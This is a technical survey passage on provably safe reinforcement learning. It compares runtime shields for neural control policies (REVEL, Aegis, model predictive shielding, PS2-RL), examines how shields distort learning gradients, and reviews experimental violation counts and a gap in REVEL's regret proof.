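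In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting each variable's range once gives 2 regions for one variable, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. If a network's behaviour is curved in every direction, a close piecewise-linear copy needs cuts in every direction.

REVEL doesn't have to make all these cuts. Each accepted cut adds one region, so ten cuts add at most ten regions in any dimension. In a large state space, the fallback controller imitates the network less closely, but a rough copy may be good enough because the controller acts only when the monitor rejects the network's action.

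The results of Zhu and colleagues support this up to a point. Their programs needed between one and four linear rules, and the number did not rise with the number of variables:

| Benchmark | Variables | Linear rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 4 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 |

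The strictness of the safety requirement seems to matter more. For the pendulum, one rule was enough when the limit was 90°, but a limit of 23° required three. The first two of these are almost the same, −17.28η − 10.09ω and −17.34η − 10.74ω, so the second piece was probably needed because one polynomial couldn't enclose enough starting states, not because the pendulum needed different handling there. With linear conditions the counts could be higher. The invariant for the car and the wall took 45 linear inequalities, although its controller has only two rules.

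A more basic limitation is that REVEL needs an initial safe shield. It improves a controller by moving from one proved box to the next, so it cannot start until some controller has a proof. Anderson and colleagues built the first shield for each problem by hand, and two reviewers singled out the need for an initial shield.

This is easy for the car, because it can brake, but it could take most of the effort for a drone in gusty wind. The first controller can be very cautious, though, since REVEL may improve it later. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) requires more work from the human designer, because experts specify the shield themselves, in a form that lets it become more permissive as the agent gathers knowledge while running.

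### Programmatic runtime shields

In software research, a programmatic runtime shield is a short program that runs beside a neural network and corrects its unsafe commands. Zhu and colleagues' shields are an example. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, tried to make such programs much smaller. Their method, Aegis, uses one linear rule K and one number λ. If the network's action in state s differs from K(s) by more than λ, the shield applies K(s). Otherwise, it lets the network act. For a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω, the rule is −0.48η − 1.29ω and λ is 0.59. The corresponding shield from Zhu and colleagues' method evaluates a 15-term polynomial at every step.

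To find K, Aegis first approximates the physics near one state by a linear model. It then uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory, to get a rule that balances deviations from the target against the effort of correcting them. Using only linear programming, Aegis computes all the starting states from which this rule keeps the linear model safe forever. If some required starting states are missing, it adjusts the rule using those states and checks again. In the pendulum example, the first rule failed in the corner where the angle is 20° and the angular velocity is 20° per second. Changing the coefficients by about 1% fixed this.

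Aegis finds λ by searching in simulation, and no proof covers the result. It runs the network and the rule together, counts violations and unnecessary interventions, and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which value to try next.

| Shield | Fallback controller | Overrides the network when | What the proof covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderson and colleagues | Linear rules, selected by linear conditions | a possible next state is outside φ | Any network with the shield, for a bounded number of steps |
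| Zhu and colleagues | Linear rules, selected by polynomial conditions | the predicted next state is outside every invariant | Any network with the shield, for unlimited time |
| Shi and colleagues | One linear rule | its action differs from the rule's by more than λ | The linear rule alone, on a linear model |

In a May 2025 revision prepared for *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, Shi and colleagues compared their Aegis shields with Zhu and colleagues' shields on eight control systems. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the networks alone had 79 unsafe runs on average, and the networks with either shield had none. The Aegis shields added less than half as much running time as Zhu and colleagues', used about a quarter of the memory, and took 112 seconds on average to build, compared with 337. They also intervened less often, 313 times compared with 473,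 though one cart-pole system accounts for almost two thirds of that difference.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. Shi and colleagues' tests also show that the shield's safety depends heavily on λ. When they chose λ at random, an average of 117 runs were unsafe, more than with no shield. A threshold that is too high can't explain the increase, because the shield would then leave the network alone. Some of the interventions must have caused failures, presumably by switching to the linear rule in states from which that rule had not been proved safe.

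Under the threshold rule, the executed action is always K(s) plus an error of at most λ, whatever the network does, and this bound could support a proof. For the settling car, an error of λ in the action changes the speed by 0.1λ per step. By the earlier calculation for gusts, such errors can move the car by at most λ in total. Without errors, the car never gets further than 1.25 from its stopping point, so with a wall at 1.5, any λ up to 0.25 is safe for every network. But with λ = 1.6, a network that always adds 1.6 to the linear rule's action would drive the car into the wall without ever triggering the shield. Tuning in simulation would reveal this only if the tested network happened to behave that way.

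This matters for exploration because Aegis tunes λ to one trained network, while a learning agent's network keeps changing. A proved λ would remain valid throughout training, but it would keep the agent close to the linear rule everywhere, even far from danger. A monitor based on φ lets the agent act freely until it reaches the edge of the invariant. Even with tuned thresholds, Shi and colleagues' networks lost most of their advantage over the linear rule when shielded, although the shield intervened only about once in every three runs. The networks took 13.3 steps on average to settle without a shield and 23.6 with one, compared with 25.1 for the linear rule alone.

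Aegis also requires the permitted states to form a convex region, so it can't handle an obstacle in the middle of the space. Shi and colleagues write that Zhu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, but this seems too strong. Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle to their self-driving benchmark and still found a verified shield, which prevented all 203 of the network's failures. The set of valid polynomials in their method is convex, since a mixture of two valid ones is also valid, but the invariant and the permitted region don't have to be.

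The most useful part of Aegis for safe exploration may be its search for the linear rule. This search needs only a model and a reward function, whereas Zhu and colleagues' search needs a trained network to imitate. Where the physics is close to linear and the model's error has a proved bound, a similar search could produce REVEL's first shield, which a person currently has to build.

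## How a shield changes what the agent learns

In REVEL, each shield after the first imitates a network trained under the previous shield. That network's training data is unusual because it doesn't include the outcomes of actions the shield rejected.

### REVEL's loop

Each round of REVEL starts from a fallback controller g with a proved invariant φ. Anderson and colleagues divide the round into three steps:

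1. Lift: train a fresh network f to imitate g, and combine f, g and φ into the shielded policy h.
2. Update: let the agent act with h, and improve f by policy gradient. This method estimates from experience how the expected cost depends on the network's weights, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it.
3. Project: search for a provably safe piecewise-linear controller g′ that imitates h, and compute its invariant φ′. The next round starts from g′ and φ′.

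No step can break safety. Lifting and updating change only f, and h is safe for any network. Projecting is a calculation on the model, and the new pair replaces the old one only once it has its own proof. The switch should happen between episodes, because φ′ contains every starting state but not necessarily the agent's current state. For example, a car at x = 9.3 with v = 1 is inside the invariant for full braking, but a new fallback controller that braked at half strength would take a distance of 1.05 to stop it, so the car would hit the wall.

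The loop is a form of mirror descent, which extends a simple method for minimising a cost over a restricted set of points. The simple method takes a step downhill, ignoring the restriction, and then moves to the nearest permitted point. Mirror descent does the same with a more general measure of "nearest". Given a convex function R, the measure is

D(x, y) = R(x) − R(y) − ⟨∇R(y), x − y⟩

D is the gap at x between R and its tangent at y. If R is half the squared length of a vector, D is half the squared distance between x and y. In REVEL, each point is a policy, and the permitted policies are the piecewise-linear controllers with a proof of safety. REVEL takes the descent step in the larger space that includes neural networks, where policy gradients are available.

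As published, the algorithm starts each round with a network that copies the new shield. The network therefore keeps only the learned behavior that a piecewise-linear controller can imitate, and it has to relearn the rest. Anderson and colleagues built five new shields per training run.

### A bound on the cost of the shields

Anderson and colleagues also bound how far the shields g₁, …, g_T from T rounds fall short of the best controller g* in the piecewise-linear class:

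E[(J(g₁) + … + J(g_T)) / T] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J·ζ)

The left side is the expected gap between the shields' average cost and the lowest possible cost, known as the regret. The O means "at most a constant times". The other symbols are:

- σ²: a bound on the variance of the gradient estimates
- ε: a bound on the projection error, meaning the distance between the shield found and the exact projection
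- β: a bound on the bias that sampling adds to the gradient estimates
- L_J: a bound on how fast the gradient of J changes from one policy to another
- ζ: a bound on the probability that the shield intervenes

More rounds shrink only the 1/T part of the bound. The rest depends on the projection error, the sampling bias and the intervention rate. With five shields per run, √(1/T) is still about 0.45, so the bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting results. It also covers only the shields, not the networks that earn most of the reward.

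The proof assumes that the policies form a bounded vector space, that the gradient of J changes smoothly, and that every action a policy might take has a probability above some fixed δ. It also assumes that the cost J is convex, so the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Convexity fails in ordinary tasks. If a pillar stands between a robot and its goal, passing on the left and passing on the right may be equally good, but the average of the two policies drives straight at the pillar. J also isn't convex in the neural network weights that the algorithm actually adjusts.

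### A gap in the proof

The term L_J·ζ comes from REVEL's approximation of the gradient, which counts only the steps where the network acts. Let Z be 1 on those steps and 0 on steps where the fallback controller acts. Let X be one step's contribution to the full gradient, ∇log h(a|s)·Q(s, a), where Q is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then following h. The full gradient is E[X], and REVEL's approximation is E[ZX].

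The appendix splits this into two parts:

E[ZX] = E[Z]·E[X] + Cov(Z, X)

The first part differs from E[X] by at most ζ times the length of the full gradient. The proof bounds the covariance by applying |Cov(Z, X)| ≤ √(Var(Z)·Var(X)) to each component of X and using Var(Z) ≤ 1. This leaves a constant that doesn't shrink with ζ, and the last line of the proof drops it without justification. If the constant is kept, the argument allows a large bias even for a shield that never intervenes.

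The gap can be closed. If the shield intervenes with probability p, the variance of Z is p(1 − p), which is at most ζ. The covariance is then of order √ζ, so the bias vanishes as interventions become rare, though more slowly than the paper states. A more direct argument recovers the stated order. The proof already takes X to be bounded, say by M, and therefore

‖E[X] − E[ZX]‖ = ‖E[(1 − Z)X]‖ ≤ ζ·M

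So the bias shrinks in proportion to ζ, but with M in place of L_J. M can be large because the gradient of log h involves dividing by the action's probability, which may be as low as δ. The bias does not affect safety, which depends only on g, φ and the worst-case model.

### What a rejected action contributes

Anderson and colleagues reason that the network learns nothing useful while the shield acts, because the executed action does not depend on f. This is exactly true of a network that outputs a single action in each state. DDPG trains networks of this kind, and REVEL's code builds on an implementation of it. For example, at x = 9.3 with v = 1, the monitor accepts accelerations up to about 0.4545. If the network outputs 1, the shield replaces it with full braking. It would do the same for 0.99, so the gradient is zero.

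A network that draws its actions at random can still learn from rejected ones. Suppose it draws the acceleration from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 0.1, and the return equals the acceleration the car executes. When μ is at the limit of 0.4545, half the proposals are rejected and the car executes a = −1 instead. The expected return then changes with μ at a rate of −5.3, so learning pushes the mean down into the safe range. When μ is 0.85, almost every proposal is rejected, and the rate is only about −0.002.

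Action projection instead maps every proposal above the limit to a ≈ 0.4545. The expected return then rises with μ at a rate equal to the probability that a proposal is safe. This rate is 0.5 when μ is at the limit, 0.16 when μ is one standard deviation above it and 0.02 when μ is two above. The rate is never negative, so learning keeps pushing the mean further into the unsafe range, though more and more weakly.

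Some methods deliberately leave the fallback controller's steps out of the gradient calculation. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) prove that this can give an unbiased gradient for the network and fallback controller together, provided that the rewards from those steps still count towards the return. The probability of a run is a product of one factor per step, and the fallback controller's factors don't contain the network's weights, so they drop out of the derivative. The usual correction for data from another controller reweights the steps by how likely the network was to choose the same action, but this is undefined when the fallback controller is deterministic.

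Their theorem requires a takeover rule that depends on the state alone. REVEL's monitor also checks the proposed action, so the chance of a takeover depends on the network. In the braking example with μ at the limit, leaving out the rejected proposals would give a rate of −1.3 instead of −5.3.

### Projection in the environment or in the policy

A designer can treat projection as part of the environment, so that the agent records the action it proposed and sees only the result. Alternatively, the designer can make projection the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs and proves that the best achievable return is the same in both.

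The choice between the two designs makes no difference for algorithms that draw actions at random and estimate the value of states but not of individual actions, such as A2C. Markgraf and colleagues show that, for these algorithms, both designs produce identical updates at every step if they start from the same weights.

The designs differ for algorithms like TD3, whose policy outputs one action and improves it using a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each action. In both designs, many unsafe actions lead to the same safe one, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If projection belongs to the environment, a perfect critic gives all these unsafe actions the same value, so the policy has no direction in which to improve. A real critic is imperfect and rarely gives them exactly the same value, which can help. If projection belongs to the policy, the critic evaluates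 only safe actions, but the derivative of the safe action with respect to the proposed action is zero in the direction of the projection, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

With several action variables, projection removes only part of the gradient. If a proposal lies outside a flat boundary of the safe set, the gradient can still move it along the boundary, but not towards it. At a corner of the safe set, projection removes more components of the gradient. Replacing the proposal with a fallback controller's action removes the whole gradient for a deterministic policy, because the executed action no longer depends on the proposal.

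Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a household's energy use. Treating projection as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy on every task except the pendulum when they used TD3 without a remedy for aliasing. Several runs with projection in the policy never converged.

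### Restoring the lost gradient

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield corrects an action, typically w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. At x = 9.3 with w = 1, the agent would lose 0.30 for proposing an acceleration of 1 and 0.02 for proposing 0.6, so it can again tell these actions apart. Its estimates of future reward also include the penalty, so it learns to avoid situations where corrections are likely. However, the penalty changes the task, and a large w could keep the car away from the best rewards, which are near the wall.

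A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and include the squared distance in the loss that the policy minimises in training. This term moves an unsafe proposal towards the boundary of the safe set but has no effect once the proposal reaches it. If the best acceleration were 0.2, this term alone would bring the proposal only to 0.4545. For projection in the policy, Markgraf and colleagues also propose a separate critic that predicts the total of all future penalties. This critic can move a proposal into the interior of the safe set.

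Both the extra term and the penalty critic improved TD3 on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on balancing and energy management, where safe behaviour and good performance largely coincide, while the extra term did better in navigation, where the best path runs close to the obstacles. One of the two always did at least as well as a reward penalty with projection in the environment, but differentiating through the projection took 3 to 12 times the computation. These comparisons use the best of four values of w for each method, so they don't show how hard it is to find a good value. On the pendulum, large reward penalties hurt TD3 considerably, and in navigation every remedy made A2C slightly worse.

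*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) studies a setting where the lost gradient matters more. The learning algorithm, SHAC, uses a differentiable simulator to compute directly how the reward depends on each action. The shield sits between the policy and the simulator, so every gradient has to pass through it.

The ray mask, which was tested alongside projection, pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set by an amount that depends on the action's distance from the centre. It preserves some gradient in every direction, but it also changes safe actions. At x = 9.3, the centre of the safe range is −0.27. The basic ray mask turns a proposed action of 1 into 0.4545, as projection does, but it also turns a safe action of 0.4 into 0.11. A version based on the hyperbolic tangent turns 0.4 into 0.29, so it distorts safe actions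 less, but its gradients for unsafe actions are weaker.

On the quadrotor, SHAC averaged a return of −157 without a shield, −251 with the basic ray mask and −333 with projection. Adding the squared-distance term to projection made it perform as well as unshielded training. On the pendulum, which has only one action variable, projection can erase the whole gradient. Two of 10 pendulum runs got stuck with projection, compared with 1 of 10 without a shield, but this difference is too small to prove much.

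The right choice also depends on the learning algorithm. In the energy task, the ray mask raised SHAC's average return from about −114,000 to −8,800. With PPO, an algorithm that learns from samples, the same mask lowered the average return from about −2,700 to −339,000. In the pendulum task, projection made training four to five times slower and the ray mask seven to ten times slower.

### Dependence on the shield

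The network that always outputs full acceleration parks the car at x = 9.99 when the shield is on and drives it into the wall when the shield is off. Rewards earned under the shield don't measure how a policy behaves without it, so a policy that performs excellently with its shield can be useless on its own.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured this with simulated robots that have to cross paths without touching. During training, a filter based on barrier functions corrected the robots' actions, and their method's training runs had no collisions. After the filter was removed, robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that evaluates its own proposed actions, collided in 98.3% of episodes.

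They identified two causes. Aliasing makes SAC overvalue unsafe proposals, because the filter has always corrected them. The filter also keeps robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of escaping one. They addressed the first cause with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from executed actions. For the second, they generated artificial near-collision states, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to imitate it. This step, called distillation, requires no dangerous trials.

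| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

All these policies trained with three robots and ran without the filter. Learning only from executed actions removed most collisions with three robots but did not help with 16, where crowding produced states missing from the training data. Distillation helped more there. The safer policies reached slightly fewer goals with three robots, partly because the filter itself gets only 95% of the robots to their goals in that setting.

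Even with no collisions in 300 episodes, the true collision rate could still be about 1%. For robots that set their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that if the policy never falls short of the filter's condition by more than ν, no robot cuts into its safety margin by more than ν/α, where α is a constant of the filter. But the training loss controls the shortfall only on average over the sampled states, so it gives a bound on the probability of a collision, not a worst-case proof.

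Daneshmand and colleagues bound how much a network's return can differ with and without its fallback controller. When future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the bound is informative only if the network on its own would spend less than 1% of its discounted time outside the region where it is allowed to act. They also train the network to copy the fallback controller's actions, but only from interventions that succeeded. In simulation, this raised the final reward of a four-legged "Ant" robot by about 2,500, on a task where they count 2,250 as success. Their fallback controllers have no safety proof, and the robots still sometimes fell during training.

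An agent doesn't always come to depend on its shield. In a drifting-car task, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports large corrections early in training and smaller ones later, though it illustrates this with only three episodes. Dependence also doesn't matter much if the shield stays on during deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), the return fell when the filter was added only after training, because the policy had not adapted to the corrections.

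### When a shield costs no performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a shield that stays on does not rule out the best behaviour if it is a perfect filter. An action is safe if it keeps all possible next states in the viability kernel. A perfect filter, or maximally permissive shield, passes every safe action and replaces any other action with a safe one.

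The argument compares two ways of computing the best possible value V(s) of a state. Write F(s, a) for the action the filter executes when the agent proposes a, r for the reward, s' for the next state and γ for the discount factor:

With the filter: V(s) = the maximum over all actions a of r(s, F(s, a)) + γE[V(s')]

With safe actions only: V(s) = the maximum over safe actions a of r(s, a) + γE[V(s')]

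The filter outputs exactly the safe actions, so the maxima in both equations are over the same set of executed actions. Each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two solutions are the same. An agent that comes within some margin of the best return in the filtered environment therefore also comes within that margin of the best safe policy's return, as long as the filter stays on. This holds whether the filter replaces unsafe actions or projects them.

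The theorem also requires that every episode start in the kernel, that rewards be bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter change over time. REVEL's shields do change, so the theorem could apply only between changes. Oh and colleagues add that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, but only if its own conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there. The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes. Aliasing can therefore still slow learning or leave it stuck, even though the best policy remains available.

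With a smaller invariant φ, the same argument guarantees only the best policy that stays inside φ. This restriction can make the car slower. In continuous time, with full acceleration and full braking, the car can drive from x = 0 to a stop at the wall in 6.3 seconds. If the fallback controller brakes at half strength, the monitor makes the car slow down earlier, and the best possible time is 7.7 seconds, about 22% longer. Recovering that time requires a better shield rather than more training. Loose bounds in the worst-case model, like those on the water tank's outflow, have a similar effect.

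Anderson and colleagues' criticism of fixed shields therefore still applies to imperfect ones, such as the hand-built shields that REVEL generally starts from. Oh and colleagues say a perfect filter can be computed exactly only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, and their experiments, with 40 and 72 observed variables, use learned approximations. One of their filters works like model predictive shielding and checks that the car can still reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, and the final return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. Another filter, which needed less computation and relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

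## What experiments show about safety during training

Oh and colleagues had to count violations to find out how well their learned estimate of safety worked. For a shield with a worst-case proof, one already knows before the experiment that the count should be zero. One therefore has to ask both whether any violations occurred and what a run without them adds to the proof.

### What a count of zero tests

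The theorem behind a shield assumes that the model P# is correct, that episodes start in φ, and that the program runs the monitor and the fallback controller correctly. A run without violations provides some evidence that these conditions hold, because a wrong model or a programming error could have caused a violation, but it doesn't make the theorem any more valid.

Suppose a programmer writes the car's monitor with the continuous-time stopping distance v²/2 instead of D(v). The theorem about φ is still true, but the program no longer implements it. A network that always outputs full acceleration exposes the mistake in one episode. The monitor lets the car accelerate for 31 steps, makes it brake for six, and then accepts one more acceleration at x = 6.36 with v = 2.5. After that, even full braking can't stop the car in time, and it is at x = 10.02 by step 60.

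A network that drove slowly and stopped well short of the wall would never expose the mistake. A count of zero violations is therefore better evidence if the shield intervened often, and papers should report interventions as well as violations. Even many episodes without a violation can miss a rare failure, like the one in König and colleagues' CartPole policy.

A training run with zero safety violations on a physical machine tests both the code and the model. In a simulator, the same equations often define both the environment and P#, so such a run tests little besides the code.

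Experiments can also cover steps that a proof does not. Wu et al. (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, verified that trained controllers were safe for a limited number of steps on five control problems, and also reported no safety violations over entire episodes. For any steps beyond those verified, the experiments are the only evidence of safety.

### REVEL on ten simulated tasks

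Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks with continuous actions, training it five times per task from different random seeds. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, in episodes of up to 100 steps. The mountain-car runs lasted 200,000 steps and the runs on the three obstacle tasks lasted 400,000, in episodes of up to 200 steps. REVEL built its five new shields at even intervals.

The experiments compared REVEL with two algorithms that have no worst-case guarantee. DDPG was trained with a reward penalty for violations, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) with its limit on the average number of violations per episode lowered from 25 to 1. The table gives the average number of violations per run and the share of REVEL's training time spent building shields.

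| Task | What is unsafe | DDPG | CPO | REVEL's time on shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mountain-car | Going over the left-hand crest | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| road | Speeding | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| road-2d | Speeding | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95% |
| noisy-road | Speeding | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93% |
| noisy-road-2d | Speeding | 107.4 | 0 | 96% |
| obstacle | Hitting an obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 87% |
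| obstacle2 | Hitting an obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 83% |
| pendulum | Swinging too fast | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8% |
| acc (cruise control) | Hitting the car in front | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| car-racing | Hitting an obstacle while circling it | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78% |

Both algorithms violated the safety rule on eight of the ten tasks. The violation counts appear to be of steps, not episodes. A pendulum run has about 1,000 full-length episodes, so CPO's 9,906 violations there are about one step in ten.

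CPO's average stayed within its limit of 1 violation per episode on all of the ten tasks except noisy-road and pendulum. On acc, its 673 violations in about 1,000 episodes were within this limit, although a violation there means hitting another car.

Some of the policies were still unsafe after training. In the example trajectories that Anderson and colleagues plotted, DDPG cut across a corner of the obstacle on obstacle2, and both DDPG and CPO ran into the lead car on acc.

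The paper reports no violation counts for REVEL itself and relies instead on the proof, which covers a bounded number of steps and depends on the hand-built models. Counting violations to confirm there were none would have been an easy and useful check, since the verifier, the monitor and the models are all programs that can contain mistakes.

### What the guarantee cost

REVEL lost little performance on most tasks. Anderson and colleagues judge it competitive with DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks and slightly worse on two. The loss on the remaining task was presumably larger. REVEL did better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two.

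Updating the shield helped less often than the paper's argument against fixed shields might suggest. REVEL beat a version that kept its first, hand-built shield throughout training on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on noisy-road and mountain-car. In the acc trajectories, the updated shield let REVEL's car close the gap faster and brake later than the car with the fixed shield, still without a crash.

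Across eight tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its computing time building shields. On noisy-road-2d, building five shields took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. Shields for the two-dimensional road tasks took about twice as long to build as those for the one-dimensional ones. On pendulum and acc, where the safety rules are relatively simple, all five shields together took less than two minutes.

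On the six tasks where updating the shield had no reported advantage, the first shield alone would have given the same kind of guarantee with a fraction of the computation. Updating seems worthwhile mainly where the hand-built shield is poor, which may be hard to know before trying.

### The same tasks in later papers

Three of REVEL's authors used the ten tasks again two years later. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, introduced SPICE, which learns its model during training and therefore has no worst-case proof. They also ran CPO for comparison, and most of its violation counts were very different from those in the REVEL paper:

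| Task | CPO, 2020 | CPO, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| noisy-road | 8,526.4 | 0 |
| pendulum | 9,906 | 1,933 |
| mountain-car | 3.6 | 2,374 |
| car-racing | 22.4 | 2,047 |
| obstacle | 1.0 | 708 |
| obstacle2 | 118.6 | 5,592 |
| noisy-road-2d | 0 | 286 |

Only three tasks gave similar results: road with no violations in either paper, acc with 673 and 684, and road-2d with 71 and 103.

The 2020 experiments used the CPO code from Safety Gym, a collection of test environments, with the violation limit lowered to 1, while the 2022 experiments used the original CPO code and nine seeds instead of five. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig stopped each run after 48 hours and don't report the number of steps or CPO's violation limit. Longer runs could explain some of the increases, but not the fall from 8,526 to 0.

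Chance may also have played a part. An average of 8,526.4 over five runs means 42,632 violations in total, and a single run of 100,000 steps could have produced all of them. If one run in five goes wrong like this, nine runs will all go well about 13% of the time.

These differences make precise claims about how many times safer a method is than CPO unreliable, because the ratio depends on the code, settings and seeds. Still, CPO violated the safety rule on eight of ten tasks in both papers, though noisy-road-2d replaced noisy-road among the eight in 2022. On noisy-road-2d, CPO had no violations in five runs in 2020 but averaged 286 in 2022, so a count of zero without a proof may not mean that a method is safe.

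REVEL's performance also varied. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-ran it on five of the tasks, using the original code but more standard reward functions. On the simple road task, REVEL's average return was 9.7, with a standard deviation of 16.4 across seeds. The other five methods, shielded and unshielded, all scored 22.7 with almost no variation. This suggests that some REVEL runs failed to learn an easy task.

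For REVEL, that comparison measured only the shield's interventions in test episodes after training, so it did not count violations either. On obstacle2 the shield still intervened 33.8 times per episode, in at least a sixth of the steps. Frequent interventions also loosen REVEL's regret bound.

### Comparing provably safe methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, projection and masking on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. They trained each method from ten seeds with each of five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, two versions of PPO, and DQN, which estimates the value of every action on a finite list. All three methods used the same control invariant set, so differences in their results come from how they changed the actions.

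None of the provably safe agents violated the safety rules, while the unshielded ones did, even after their learning had levelled off. The quadrotor simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the safety calculation assumed, so the assumed bounds were certain to hold. The absence of violations in that experiment therefore mainly shows that the code worked.

The shield that replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones gave the best average reward on the quadrotor and intervened less often than projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so it also needed a fallback. Projection also tended to leave the system near the edge of the invariant, where few safe actions remain for the next step. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

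Penalizing the agent whenever the shield intervened improved both replacement and projection, and raised their average reward above that of the unshielded agents. Krasowski and colleagues also tried recording the executed action instead of the proposed one. This helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO, which is designed to train on data from its current policy.

In both of these tasks, staying safe and performing well largely coincide, so a random safe action does little harm to performance. This is less likely to hold when the best route runs close to danger. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding* tested such a case with eight tasks in which an agent must get past moving obstacles. Bastani (2019) had proposed the standard method, model predictive shielding (MPS), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. In MPS, a backup policy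 replaces any action from which it could not recover. The newer method, DMPS, makes the same check, but when it rejects an action, it searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions from which the backup policy could still recover. It uses the backup policy only if that search fails.

DMPS intervened about 21 times per test episode and MPS about 90 times, averaged over the eight tasks in the paper's results table. In the hardest task, the agent had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. With one type of vehicle, the MPS backup policy kept pushing the agent back out of the first opening, and the average return under MPS was −0.9, compared with 13.0 under DMPS. MPS often intervened more frequently as training went on, because the agent learned to head straight for the goal and met the obstacles more often.

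CPO and two other algorithms without a proof failed to achieve a positive average return on any of these eight tasks, and CPO still averaged between 1.7 and 12.1 violations per test episode. Returns were poor because the agents had learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles.

The search effort in DMPS grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. DMPS also assumes a deterministic model with perfect information, a stronger requirement than a worst-case model P#.

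### A quadrotor with ten state variables

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that avoids computing a large invariant in advance. It starts from a small base set of states around a resting point or steady motion, where a simple linear controller is proven safe. It then trains a separate backup policy to reach this set as quickly as possible without entering an unsafe state. The invariant consists of all states from which the backup policy safely reaches the base set within a time T.

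No one has to verify the backup network, because the system simulates its behaviour from the current state before each decision. A poor backup policy shrinks the invariant but does not make it unsafe. For the car, the base set could be all states at rest short of the wall, with braking as the backup policy. If T is ten steps, the invariant contains only speeds up to 1, because full braking removes 0.1 per step. With half-strength braking, the limit falls to 0.5. A longer T would allow higher speeds but require more computation at every decision.

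In a second phase, the agent learns its task while a projection layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the safety constraints. These constraints come from the simulated backup run, and the learning algorithm differentiates through the projection.

Yun and colleagues tested each method on two tasks in which the reference path was designed to leave the safe region. In the first, a simple wheeled vehicle with three state variables had to follow a path that swings outside its lane. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method from ten seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed. Errors are measured in metres from the reference path.

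| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
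| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |

Learning the backup policy cut the main error by almost half or more on both tasks, with no loss of safety. This supports the earlier point that a weak backup policy makes a shield stricter than necessary.

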